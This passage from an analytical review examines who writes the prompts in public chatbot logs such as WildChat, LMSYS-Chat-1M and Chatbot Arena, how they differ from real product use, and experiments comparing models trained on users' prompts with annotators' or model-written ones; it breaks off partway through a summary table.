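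An annotator who is given a persona, such as a nurse or the owner of a small shop, imagines that person while writing. None of these studies isolates the effect of personas. A persona may have the same weakness as a script, because the annotator knows the nurse's job title but not the nurse's rota or patients.

Asking annotators to bring their own work more directly addresses their lack of a real need for the answer. But it does not remove the effect of a paid session. ThoughtTrace's participants chose their own tasks and still had much longer conversations than users in public logs. Using annotators' own work also brings back the problem of confidential documents, which their employers may not allow a data company to see.

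Developers can also recruit people who resemble the expected users. De Vries and colleagues recommend having such people make requests while a hidden person stands in for the unfinished system. This produces realistic requests before launch, but it is slow, and most of the early collections they reviewed contained only tens or hundreds of messages.

A cheaper method is to screen crowdworkers by location. *ConditionalQA* reports that questions improved significantly when they came only from people in the UK, who knew the policies better. But location is easy to fake. In *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pays far more in Europe than in the Global South. A developer who accepts only UK accounts may therefore still get questions from people who have never dealt with a British public office.

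## Whose messages are in the public chat logs?

Researchers who want real users' prompts, and developers without their own logs, mostly rely on a few public chat logs. The people in each log came to a particular website for a particular reason, which affected what they asked, so none of these logs is a random sample of chatbot users.

### What drew people to each site

To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors could use them for free and without an account if they agreed to let the researchers collect and publish their transcripts. About a quarter of the conversations used GPT-4, even though the researchers suspended that chatbot from July to October 2023 to save money.

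Free access was especially valuable to people who couldn't get ChatGPT elsewhere. About 30% of users had IP addresses in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Ai2, the research institute that publishes the dataset, says Hugging Face mainly attracts developers and other people connected to IT. It also suspects that anonymity encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site requiring registration.

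LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Zheng and colleagues' website, which was also free and needed no registration. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two anonymous models in Chatbot Arena, or compare two models they chose. The researchers kept people interested by regularly publishing model rankings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* therefore describes these visitors as evaluating models and WildChat's users as doing daily tasks. It also reports more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also treats the log as a set of evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

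But not every visitor came to test models. Nearly half of the million conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model, so many people probably typed into the first chat box they saw. Only 7,304 conversations were with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Most visitors were talking to models much weaker than the best of the time, so anyone with serious work to do had little reason to stay.

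ShareGPT grew out of a Chrome extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations. It has no record of what else the person in each conversation asked. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection of the same kind, made from public links to conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. It preserves features that earlier logs lack, such as citations and the code chatbots produced in a separate window. But it is a poor measure of how much people use each product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in a filtered release, of which 73% are from ChatGPT and only 911 are from Claude.

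WildChat's service kept running after the first release, and a later version, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, give its size, which appears here with the other logs:

| Log | Period | Conversations | Estimated users | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | 68 |
| WildChat-4.8M | Up to July 2025 | 4,743,336 | 2,641,054 | Not given |
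| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 65 |
| Chatbot Arena, early release | 2023 | 33,000 | 13,383 | 96 |
| ShareGPT | Up to April 2023 | 94,145 | Unknown | 41 |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | Unknown | 95 |

Only the language counts for WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, which Zhao and colleagues made, are comparable with one another.

### Why IP addresses miscount people

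The user estimates for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are counts of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. An office of 50 people may share one address and count as a single user, while someone who chats from home, from work and on a phone may count as three. Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed mid-conversation, and had to loosen their matching rules to link the parts of those conversations.

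Automated traffic makes the estimates worse. In WildChat-4.8M, the average address has 1.8 conversations, with a standard deviation of 248, so a few addresses must have had a very large number of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tried to remove shared networks by dropping addresses with too many conversations, countries, states or languages. Their filter removed 0.2% of the addresses, which accounted for 21% of the conversations.

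Hicke and Tomlinson also classified a conversation as produced from a template if its first 500 characters appeared in at least 100 conversations. These conversations made up 39% of the dataset. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. The next, with 145,547, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others are instructions to sort job advertisements or label names in financial text. A developer who drew 10,000 conversations at random would get about 630 copies of the Zexy instructions.

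Most of the largest templates arrived in bursts after September 2024, when the number of IP addresses also jumped. A program that sends requests through many addresses looks like many new users, so the growth from about 205,000 addresses to 2.6 million doesn't mean that thirteen times as many people used the service.

Developers who use chat logs for preference data need to limit any one person's influence, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's customers. WildChat's hashed IP addresses let them do this roughly. *RAW* (2026), a study of when chatbots refuse requests, notes that the public release of LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither user identifiers nor timestamps, so developers can't do the same there. If they split that log at random, they may test a reward model on prompts from the same people who supplied its training prompts.

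### Repetition and change in Arena traffic

Chatbot Arena continued to collect prompts long after LMSYS-Chat-1M ended. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest outside account of that traffic. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they have a stake in the subject but also access to the prompts that the Arena sent to Cohere's models.

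The site accepted at most 12,000 characters per prompt, or roughly 2,000 English words, so nobody could paste in a long contract or report. Singh and colleagues also say that developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and that users may send a disproportionate number of puzzles and mathematics problems, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". They cite a count from the early release of 33,000 conversations, in which dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer. The count is only indirect evidence of who the visitors were.

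The evidence on language is stronger because it comes from labels on the Arena's own records. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. If the leaderboard caused that rise, the site's organisers changed its prompt distribution by introducing it.

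Many prompts were repeats. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Cohere was testing extra models that March, which may have added to the figure because a comparison between two Cohere models sends the company the same prompt twice. But this can't explain repetition from one month to the next. Of the prompts sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

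Some Arena prompts recur from month to month, so a developer who trains on one month's prompts and tests on the next month's will test partly on prompts the model has already seen. The Arena removes duplicates before releasing prompts publicly, so the public data doesn't show this repetition. Removing duplicates makes the data more varied but also hides which questions people ask most often.

Most of the Arena's prompts go to companies and never reach the public. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to that model, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Their fine-tuning experiment suggests that training on the prompts mainly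 improves performance on the Arena itself.

### What people ask in actual products

The most direct test of a public log compares it with private records from a product, using the same method for both. Hicke and Tomlinson did this with WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They had GPT-4o mini sort English-interface Copilot conversations from April to September 2024, and WildChat conversations from before September 2024, into 30 subjects. They call users active on up to 10 days "low activity" and those active on 26 or more "high activity". The average shares for some subjects were:

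| Subject | WildChat, low activity | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Health and medicine | 4.7% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Home and cars | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Even brief users of WildChat's service asked for far more creative writing and programming than Copilot's most frequent users did, and they seldom asked about running a household. WildChat's mix of subjects differed from that of low-activity Copilot users by 0.28 and from that of high-activity ones by 0.19, on a measure where zero means two mixes are identical. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat overrepresents "power" users and shouldn't stand in for the average person.

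Some of the gap comes from differences between the products. Copilot was attached to a search engine, Bing, so people who wanted a short story may not have thought of using it. At the start of the study, 62% of its tasks were simple factual lookups. But users of ChatGPT, which began as a stand-alone chatbot, also differ from those in the public logs. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans up to mid-2025, three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Coding, the most common subject in LMSYS-Chat-1M, was a niche use.

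OpenAI also sorted messages by purpose. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, and in 40% they wanted the model to produce something, such as a draft or a plan. The remaining 11% were personal reflection, exploration or play. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. Public logs also contain many non-work messages, but a larger share of these are stories and role-play, and a smaller share are everyday questions, such as those about a boiler or a holiday.

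Comparisons across studies are only approximate. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of their English WildChat sample as coding, compared with 14.5% in Hicke and Tomlinson's table. The two teams used different classifiers and conversations, and Hicke and Tomlinson averaged over users so that heavy users would not dominate.

### Private matters

Karnam and colleagues collected chats that people had mostly written without knowing that researchers would read them. They recruited 300 people through Prolific who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. These people used their rights under European data protection law to request their chat histories from OpenAI, then donated them. The donated histories contain 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, most of them from before recruitment began in July 2025.

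Health was the most common subject in the donated conversations, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. In Hicke and Tomlinson's WildChat figures, health is 4.7%, and business and finance together are 6.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers differ and the donors were committed users who were paid about $10 to share their data and complete a survey. But the results fit Karnam and colleagues' concern that people hold back when they know strangers will read their messages.

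This concern and Ai2's suspicion that WildChat's anonymity loosened people's inhibitions could both be right. Someone who isn't logged in may be happy to publish a sexual role-play, but not a description of their symptoms or debts, which could identify them. WildChat would then contain too many sexual prompts and too few personal questions about health or money. A reward model trained on it would see more examples of explicit fiction than of questions about worrying test results.

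The donors also had longer conversations. Karnam and colleagues compared them with 300 of the 837 WildChat addresses that met the same activity requirements. The donors had 6.0 exchanges per conversation, while the WildChat users had 2.6. The donors' conversations lasted an average of 16.6 hours from first message to last, compared with 0.4 hours for the WildChat users. People with their own accounts can return to a conversation the next day and add to it, but prompts taken from WildChat include few examples of this.

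### Business and agentic use

WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Chatbot Arena collect nothing from company accounts. OpenAI's researchers studied traffic from such accounts in *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Across 973 organisations that used ChatGPT Enterprise, the most common tasks were writing, communication and synthesising information, but employees also used it for data analysis, legal work and finance. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from organisations that already used it.

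Businesses also connect models directly to their own software. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its API followed a pattern of automation, compared with about half of use in its Claude.ai chat product. WildChat's templated conversations may be the closest thing to this automated business use in a public log. A developer whose customers will run the same instruction on thousands of documents may want to keep a few conversations from each template, though they look like clutter to a researcher studying conversation.

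Agentic use is a larger gap in the public chat logs. Anthropic says in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post or article had one human prompt. The same task can therefore yield either a series of small corrections to judge or one request followed by a lot of unsupervised work.

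Agentic use is growing quickly, but how much of it there is depends on the unit. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent, whose weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. They report these figures for the 28 days up to 11 June:

| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
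|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |

On individual accounts, the average Codex user therefore generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average ChatGPT user did with ChatGPT. A developer could still treat agentic requests as a small category if it wants most users to be satisfied, but not if it cares about how much work its model does, especially for business customers. The public logs in the table above help little in either case, because comparing agents requires the files and tools the agent worked with as well as the user's message. Johnston and colleagues mention one partial substitute, SWE-chat, which contains real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers.

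Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many coding questions, so it overrepresents coding relative to today's chat use. Those questions also differ in kind from the coding tasks people now give to models.

Anthropic has also argued that public datasets skew towards more casual use (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026), which appears to contradict Hicke and Tomlinson's finding about power users. The two judgements probably rest on different comparisons. WildChat's users seem expert compared with people looking things up in Bing, but casual compared with Claude's users, who do a lot of professional work.

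### Prompts from 2023 and 2024 in 2026

Three years of change matter partly because new users can bring different requests. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users tend to stick to their habits, but the overall mix of tasks shifted considerably in six months because newcomers used it differently from earlier users. Simple lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%.

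Many more people have started using chatbots since the early logs ended. OpenAI found that, among ChatGPT users whose first names are typically male or female, the share with female names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Adoption grew fastest in poorer countries. If newcomers keep bringing new habits, logs from 2023 mostly record what early adopters wanted, and later prompts from those same people would not have shown what newcomers want.

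What people ask also varies with the time of year and the day of the week. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use of its chat and Cowork products rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only April to August, so it has no messages from the autumn school term or the run-up to Christmas. It also has no timestamps, so researchers can't adjust for differences between the days it does cover.

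Old prompts remain useful where the task has changed little. People still ask for a cover letter, an explanation of photosynthesis or help with a short function, and a developer can collect current models' answers to a 2023 message and judge those. Some outdated messages need to be removed, such as those asking which phone to buy this year.

The old mix of subjects is a worse guide than the individual prompts, but a developer can partly correct it with Ge and colleagues' weighting, which divides each subject's share in use by its share in the log. To make WildChat match low-activity Copilot users, a travel prompt would need a weight of 3.2/0.6, or about 5.3, and a creative-writing prompt 3.5/21.6, or about 0.16. Each travel prompt would then count about 33 times as much as each creative-writing prompt, so a few unusual travel questions could have a large effect. The correction also assumes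 that WildChat users ask the same things about travel as Copilot users. Weighting also can't add requests that the log doesn't contain, such as one to reconcile a folder of invoices overnight.

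## Do models trained on real users' prompts turn out better?

The source of the prompts matters to a developer only if it changes the trained model. To test this, an experimenter would take equal numbers of prompts from annotators and from users, have the same models answer them, and have the same judges compare the answers. The experimenter would then train two copies of one starting model in the same way, one on each set of comparisons, and test both on new prompts from each source.

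Testing on only one source would not be enough, because models tend to do best on the kind of prompt they trained on. Let S(t, e) be the score of a model trained on source t and tested on source e. Users' prompts make a better model in general only if

S(users, users) > S(annotators, users) and S(users, annotators) ≥ S(annotators, annotators).

If only the first inequality holds, users' prompts are better for serving users, and annotators' prompts are better for serving annotators. A developer may only care about serving users. Each of Le and colleagues' reward models did better than the other on its own dataset, which fits this pattern, but the datasets differed in more than their prompts.

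### Game players and crowdworkers

An early experiment came close to testing this, although it trained models to imitate people and used no preference comparisons. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes a free online game, set in a medieval fantasy world, in which a player and a model each acted a character for six turns per side. An earlier dataset, LIGHT, contained 110,877 lines of dialogue set in the same world, written by 1,052 paid crowdworkers. The game attracted 13,188 players, who wrote 230,992 lines of training data.

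The models saw a conversation so far and had to pick the line that the person had really written next from a list of 20. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. These are the results on players' conversations:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the crowdworkers' lines | 80.63% |
| The same number of players' lines | 83.59% |
| All the players' lines | 85.95% |
| All the lines from both | 87.2% |

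Training on players' lines instead of an equal amount of crowdworkers' lines reduced errors by about 15%. Adding the crowdworkers' lines to all the players' lines raised accuracy further.

The difference in cost was larger. Reaching 80.63% accuracy cost over eight times as much with crowdworkers as with players. Most of that gap came from the price per line. Players were unpaid, and the advertisements the researchers bought to attract them cost about a fifth as much per line as crowdworkers did. The rest came from needing about 1.6 times as many lines from crowdworkers. These savings depend on having a game that people want to play. When the developers gave players more choices at the end of a conversation, the share who continued rose by 3.3 percentage points with the same model.

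Players also wrote about different things. They used "smiles" 12.9 times as often as the crowdworkers, "stab" 8.5 times as often and "quest" 5.4 times as often. They said "bye" four times as often, and typed "ur" 93 times as often. The crowdworkers used "peasant" and "fields" about twice as often as players did, and their lines averaged 18.3 words, compared with 11.9 for players. Shuster and colleagues conclude that players wanted excitement, while crowdworkers were more willing to discuss last year's harvest or taxes. A model trained only on the crowdworkers' lines therefore had relatively few examples of what players liked to talk about.

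The researchers also tested on crowdworkers' conversations, but without holding the amount of training data constant. They started with the crowdworkers' lines and added players' lines in two batches:

| Training data | Players' conversations | Crowdworkers' conversations | Crowdworkers' conversations in new locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' lines only | 81.61% | 87.12% | 82.43% |
| Plus 50,982 players' lines | 84.60% | 87.65% | 82.70% |
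| Plus 180,010 more | 87.63% | 87.72% | 83.48% |

Tripling the data with players' lines added six points on players' conversations and about one point or less on crowdworkers'. A model trained on players' lines alone scored 82.32% on a validation set of crowdworkers' conversations, well below the 87.12% in the first row. These results suggest that each source worked better on its own kind of conversation, though the two percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different test sets and possibly different settings.

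The equal-size comparison has another weakness. The crowdworkers talked to each other, while the players talked to models, as did the people in the test conversations. Some of the three-point lead from the players' data may therefore come from training on replies to a model's lines, regardless of who wrote them.

Live play measured more directly whether people liked the result. Adding players' lines to the training data made players 1.3 points more likely to start another conversation, with a margin of error of 0.7. The gain was 2.6 points from training the model not to repeat earlier lines and 2.5 from adjusting how generic its replies were. Even in an experiment that favoured real users' data, ordinary changes to the model seem to have helped at least as much.

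### Customers' prompts and research datasets

OpenAI tested InstructGPT against two versions of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are collections of research datasets rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that, on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a supervised baseline 73.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the FLAN model and 26.8% for the T0 model.

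InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN and T0 models is weak evidence about prompts, because only InstructGPT had gone through reinforcement learning. The supervised baseline is a fairer comparison, and labellers preferred it to both models, but labellers had written 89% of its training prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a training set made mostly of purpose-written prompts can beat research datasets on customers' requests, but not whether customers' own prompts would have done better still.

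The answers differed too, since OpenAI's labellers wrote theirs to help a customer, while many research datasets supply only a label or a short phrase. In the privacy experiment by Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, models trained on real LMSYS prompts also beat those trained on FLAN prompts, but they too were tested only on users' prompts.

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including SQuAD and French-to-English translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by also training the model on the kind of text originally used to train GPT-3. But InstructGPT could follow instructions to summarise code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of either. A model can therefore apply some of what it learns about following instructions to kinds of prompts it has rarely seen, which limits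 how much the choice of prompt source can matter.

### Adding Chatbot Arena's prompts

Researchers at Cohere and elsewhere fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. The rest of each mixture came from a private collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. All three copies trained for the same number of steps, on about 166,000 examples.

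GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena Hard. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 30% of Arena data raised the win rate by 19 points, and the next 40% raised it by seven. These are large effects for a change in the training mixture, and the researchers did not tune the training to get them. But the training and test prompts came from the same site, where visitors often repeat each other's questions. Each source also came with its own answers, so the answers changed along with the prompts. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning and a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show how these prompts would work in preference comparisons judged by people.

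The researchers treat the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena. MMLU is a poor test of that because it mostly measures knowledge that a model picks up before fine-tuning. The copy trained on 70% Arena data also scored higher than the one trained on 30%. Testing on chat prompts written by annotators would have shown whether the gains extended to other people's requests.

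### Four datasets, one base model

Wang and colleagues compared preference datasets more directly when they released HelpSteer2. They trained four reward models from the same base model, Llama 3 70B, each on a different dataset. They then tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher score:

| Training data | Who wrote the prompts | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
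|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ChatGPT users | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| Anthropic's data | Crowdworkers | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators and templates | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

The dataset with users' prompts won by almost 10 points, despite having only about 10,000 pairs of answers. But the three datasets of authored prompts differ from one another by up to 13 points, so something other than whether users or annotators wrote the prompts has a large effect on these scores.

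HelpSteer2 differed from HelpSteer in more than its prompts. One 43-billion-parameter model wrote all of HelpSteer's answers, whereas HelpSteer2's came from Nvidia models of several sizes, Mixtral and human writers. The number of annotators per answer rose from one to at least three, who rated both answers to a prompt one after the other to make their scores easier to compare. Nvidia also clarified the instructions and discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 in the early stages of the project to 0.791 in the final data. That improvement would make a reward model more accurate even if the prompts had not changed.

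The rating methods differed as well. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict all five scores. Anthropic's crowdworkers mainly chose between two replies. Wang and colleagues credit part of HelpSteer2's success to the extra information in the scores, which can help a reward model distinguish a good answer from one that is merely long. They also trained for two passes over HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, but one over the two larger datasets.

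HelpSteer2 did not score highest in every category. The model trained on Anthropic's data did best on ordinary chat, where HelpSteer2 and OpenAssistant tied for last. It also beat HelpSteer2 by 2.3 points on older preference test sets, which the overall score leaves out. HelpSteer2's lead over OpenAssistant comes almost entirely from hard chat and safety. Its strong reasoning score probably doesn't come from users' coding prompts, since Nvidia had filtered code out of the dataset.

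### Changing only the prompts

A later Nvidia experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with prompts written by a language model, keeping the starting model, the source of answers and the judge the same.

The starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had learned to imitate another model's answers to 100,000 LMSYS prompts. It wrote several answers to each prompt in the experiment, and a large Nvidia reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and a random other answer became the rejected one. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then measured how often the same reward model preferred its new answers to those of the starting model:

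| Training prompts | Win rate on new LMSYS prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Average score on new LMSYS prompts | Average score on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS users' | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.600 ± 0.006 |
| Model-written | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |

Models trained on LMSYS prompts did better on LMSYS users' requests, and models trained on model-written prompts did better on AlpacaEval. Le and colleagues' results show the same pattern on a larger scale, but here it can't be due to the answering model or the judge.

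The margins of error come from repeating the training three times. They don't account for which prompts happened to be in the test. With 1,024 LMSYS test prompts, a win rate of 70% has a sampling error of about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,024) ≈ 2.8 points

in either direction. Both models answered the same prompts, so the error in the difference between them may be smaller than two separate errors would suggest, but a lead of 3.2 points is still not large.

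The set-up favoured the LMSYS prompts in some ways. Sun and colleagues used other LMSYS prompts to choose the settings and the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), and the starting model had also trained on LMSYS prompts. Sun and colleagues do not state how many model-written prompts they used. AlpacaEval is only a partial test of the model-written prompts, because its tasks did not come from the generator that produced them.

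In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, a Meta paper, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 comparisons in each run. For every prompt, the model wrote 64 answers, and the same reward model, with an adjustment for length, picked the preferred and rejected ones.

The first set of prompts came from WildChat. For the second, the researchers used Self-Instruct, in which Llama is given two example prompts and writes a new one. For the third, they used the paper's own method, CoT-Self-Instruct, in which Llama lists what the examples have in common and plans the new prompt before writing it. They also made a filtered version of each set, favouring prompts for which even the worst answer got a high score from the reward model.

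Two versions of GPT-4 judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard. Averaging the two judges' results gives these win rates:

| Training prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.3% | 29.9% |
| WildChat users' | 46.1% | 47.7% |
| Self-Instruct | 49.5% | 45.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.6% | 54.4% |
| WildChat users', filtered | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| Self-Instruct, filtered | 50.7% | 47.6% |
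| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 56.3% | 53.0% |

Without filtering, models trained on WildChat's prompts scored higher than those trained on Self-Instruct's on Arena Hard, which consists of users' prompts, and lower on AlpacaEval. Sun and colleagues found differences in the same direction. But models trained on CoT-Self-Instruct's prompts scored higher than either on both tests, so a better generator overcame the advantage that users' prompts had on Arena Hard.

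The new prompts still depended on real users, because the generator made them by rewriting and combining requests from WildChat. The researchers had first filtered 20,000 WildChat prompts down to 4,000, and they sorted the examples by subject so that the generator would not combine a story with a coding problem. The filtered WildChat set is therefore a fairer comparison for the unfiltered CoT-Self-Instruct prompts, and it reduces their lead from about seven points to three, averaged over the two tests.

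Filtering helped WildChat more than it helped the model-written sets, which Yu and colleagues attribute to noise in human data. The filter probably removes many vague or broken requests, but it also tends to remove legitimate requests that the model handles badly. On Arena Hard, one of the two judges scored the model trained on filtered WildChat prompts slightly lower than the model trained on unfiltered ones (41.7% against 42.6%). Low-quality data was useful in the fantasy game, where removing the weakest conversations slightly lowered accuracy, though removing them also left less data to train on.

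### The same test with supervised fine-tuning

A comparison from Japan gave a clearer win to users. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took the first message of each LMSYS conversation, after removing duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic. Their rival prompts came from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model only the template that normally precedes a user's message and lets it fill in the message. In two cases, the same model answered both sets of prompts and the sets were equal in size. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each, and GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench:

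| Model that wrote the answers | Training examples | Magpie's prompts | LMSYS users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

MT-Bench's questions are hand-written, so this result is hard to explain by the test resembling the users' prompts used in training. But Ma and colleagues had a model rate the quality of the answers in the LMSYS examples and kept only the best. For the first row, they kept about a ninth of the available examples. If Magpie's set was selected less strictly, that would account for some of the gap.

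The results also varied with the model being trained. Users' prompts gave higher scores with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but OLMo 2 13B scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with a version of Magpie. The user set contained only opening messages, while that version of Magpie had longer conversations. With users' prompts, OLMo did better on the first turn of MT-Bench conversations (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse on the second (5.39 against 6.50). Using only opening messages from a log may therefore lower a model's scores on follow-up questions more than it raises them on first questions.

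Ma et al. and Yu et al. reached different conclusions about model-written prompts, but they tested different kinds. Magpie generated its prompts without examples from a log, whereas CoT-Self-Instruct generated its prompts from filtered WildChat prompts. The two studies also used different test questions and training methods. Model-written prompts vary widely in quality, as annotator-written prompts do.

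### How much the answers and training method matter

The same experiments show that the source of the answers can matter more than the source of the prompts. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original LMSYS answers, using the best one where a prompt had several, it scored 4.15 on MT-Bench. When they trained it on new answers from Llama 3.1 405B, it scored 6.82. That gain of 2.7 points is about four times the gain from replacing Magpie's prompts with users' prompts.

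The results of preference training depend on whether the model learns from answers collected in advance or from answers it writes during training. Switching to answers written during training raised Yu and colleagues' average result with WildChat prompts from 46.8% to 63.1%. The filtered CoT-Self-Instruct prompts still scored four points higher, at 67.1%. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' reactions, reports almost no improvement from answers collected in advance and recommends testing reward models with answers written during training.

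The choice of reward model can matter even more than the source of the prompts. Sun and colleagues trained a model on answers it wrote to LMSYS prompts during training, with Nvidia's reward model scoring them, and it beat the starting model 78.6% of the time. When they instead used a reward model trained on the preference pairs, still with LMSYS prompts, the win rate was only 57.3%. In that second run, the model's score from the new reward model kept rising while its score from Nvidia's fell.

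Because these effects are so large, comparing whole datasets reveals little about prompts. If two datasets differ in the quality of their judgements, that could easily hide or greatly exaggerate a real three-point difference between prompt sources.

Prompts also affect training through the answers models give to them. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from Ai2, varied the share of each subject in the preference data and found that adding more coding prompts made the model worse on coding tests. The report explains that a prompt's subject does not determine how much its two answers differ in quality. If a model gives two equally good answers to every coding question, more coding questions will teach it little about which code is better. Users' prompts might therefore help or hurt depending on whether current models' answers to them differ in quality, which can change with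 every new model.

Those experiments varied the subjects of the prompts but not their sources. The developers limited WildChat to 35% of the preference prompts, but they made that decision early and didn't base it on a test. They explained that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

### The missing comparison

Set against the conditions for a clean test, the experiments have different gaps:

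| Experiment | Prompts compared | Type of training | Equal size | Same source of answers | Same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuster and colleagues | Players' and crowdworkers' | Imitation | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly labellers' and research datasets' | Imitation | No | No | Not needed |
| Cohere model with Arena data | Arena visitors' and a private mix | Imitation | Yes | No | Not needed |
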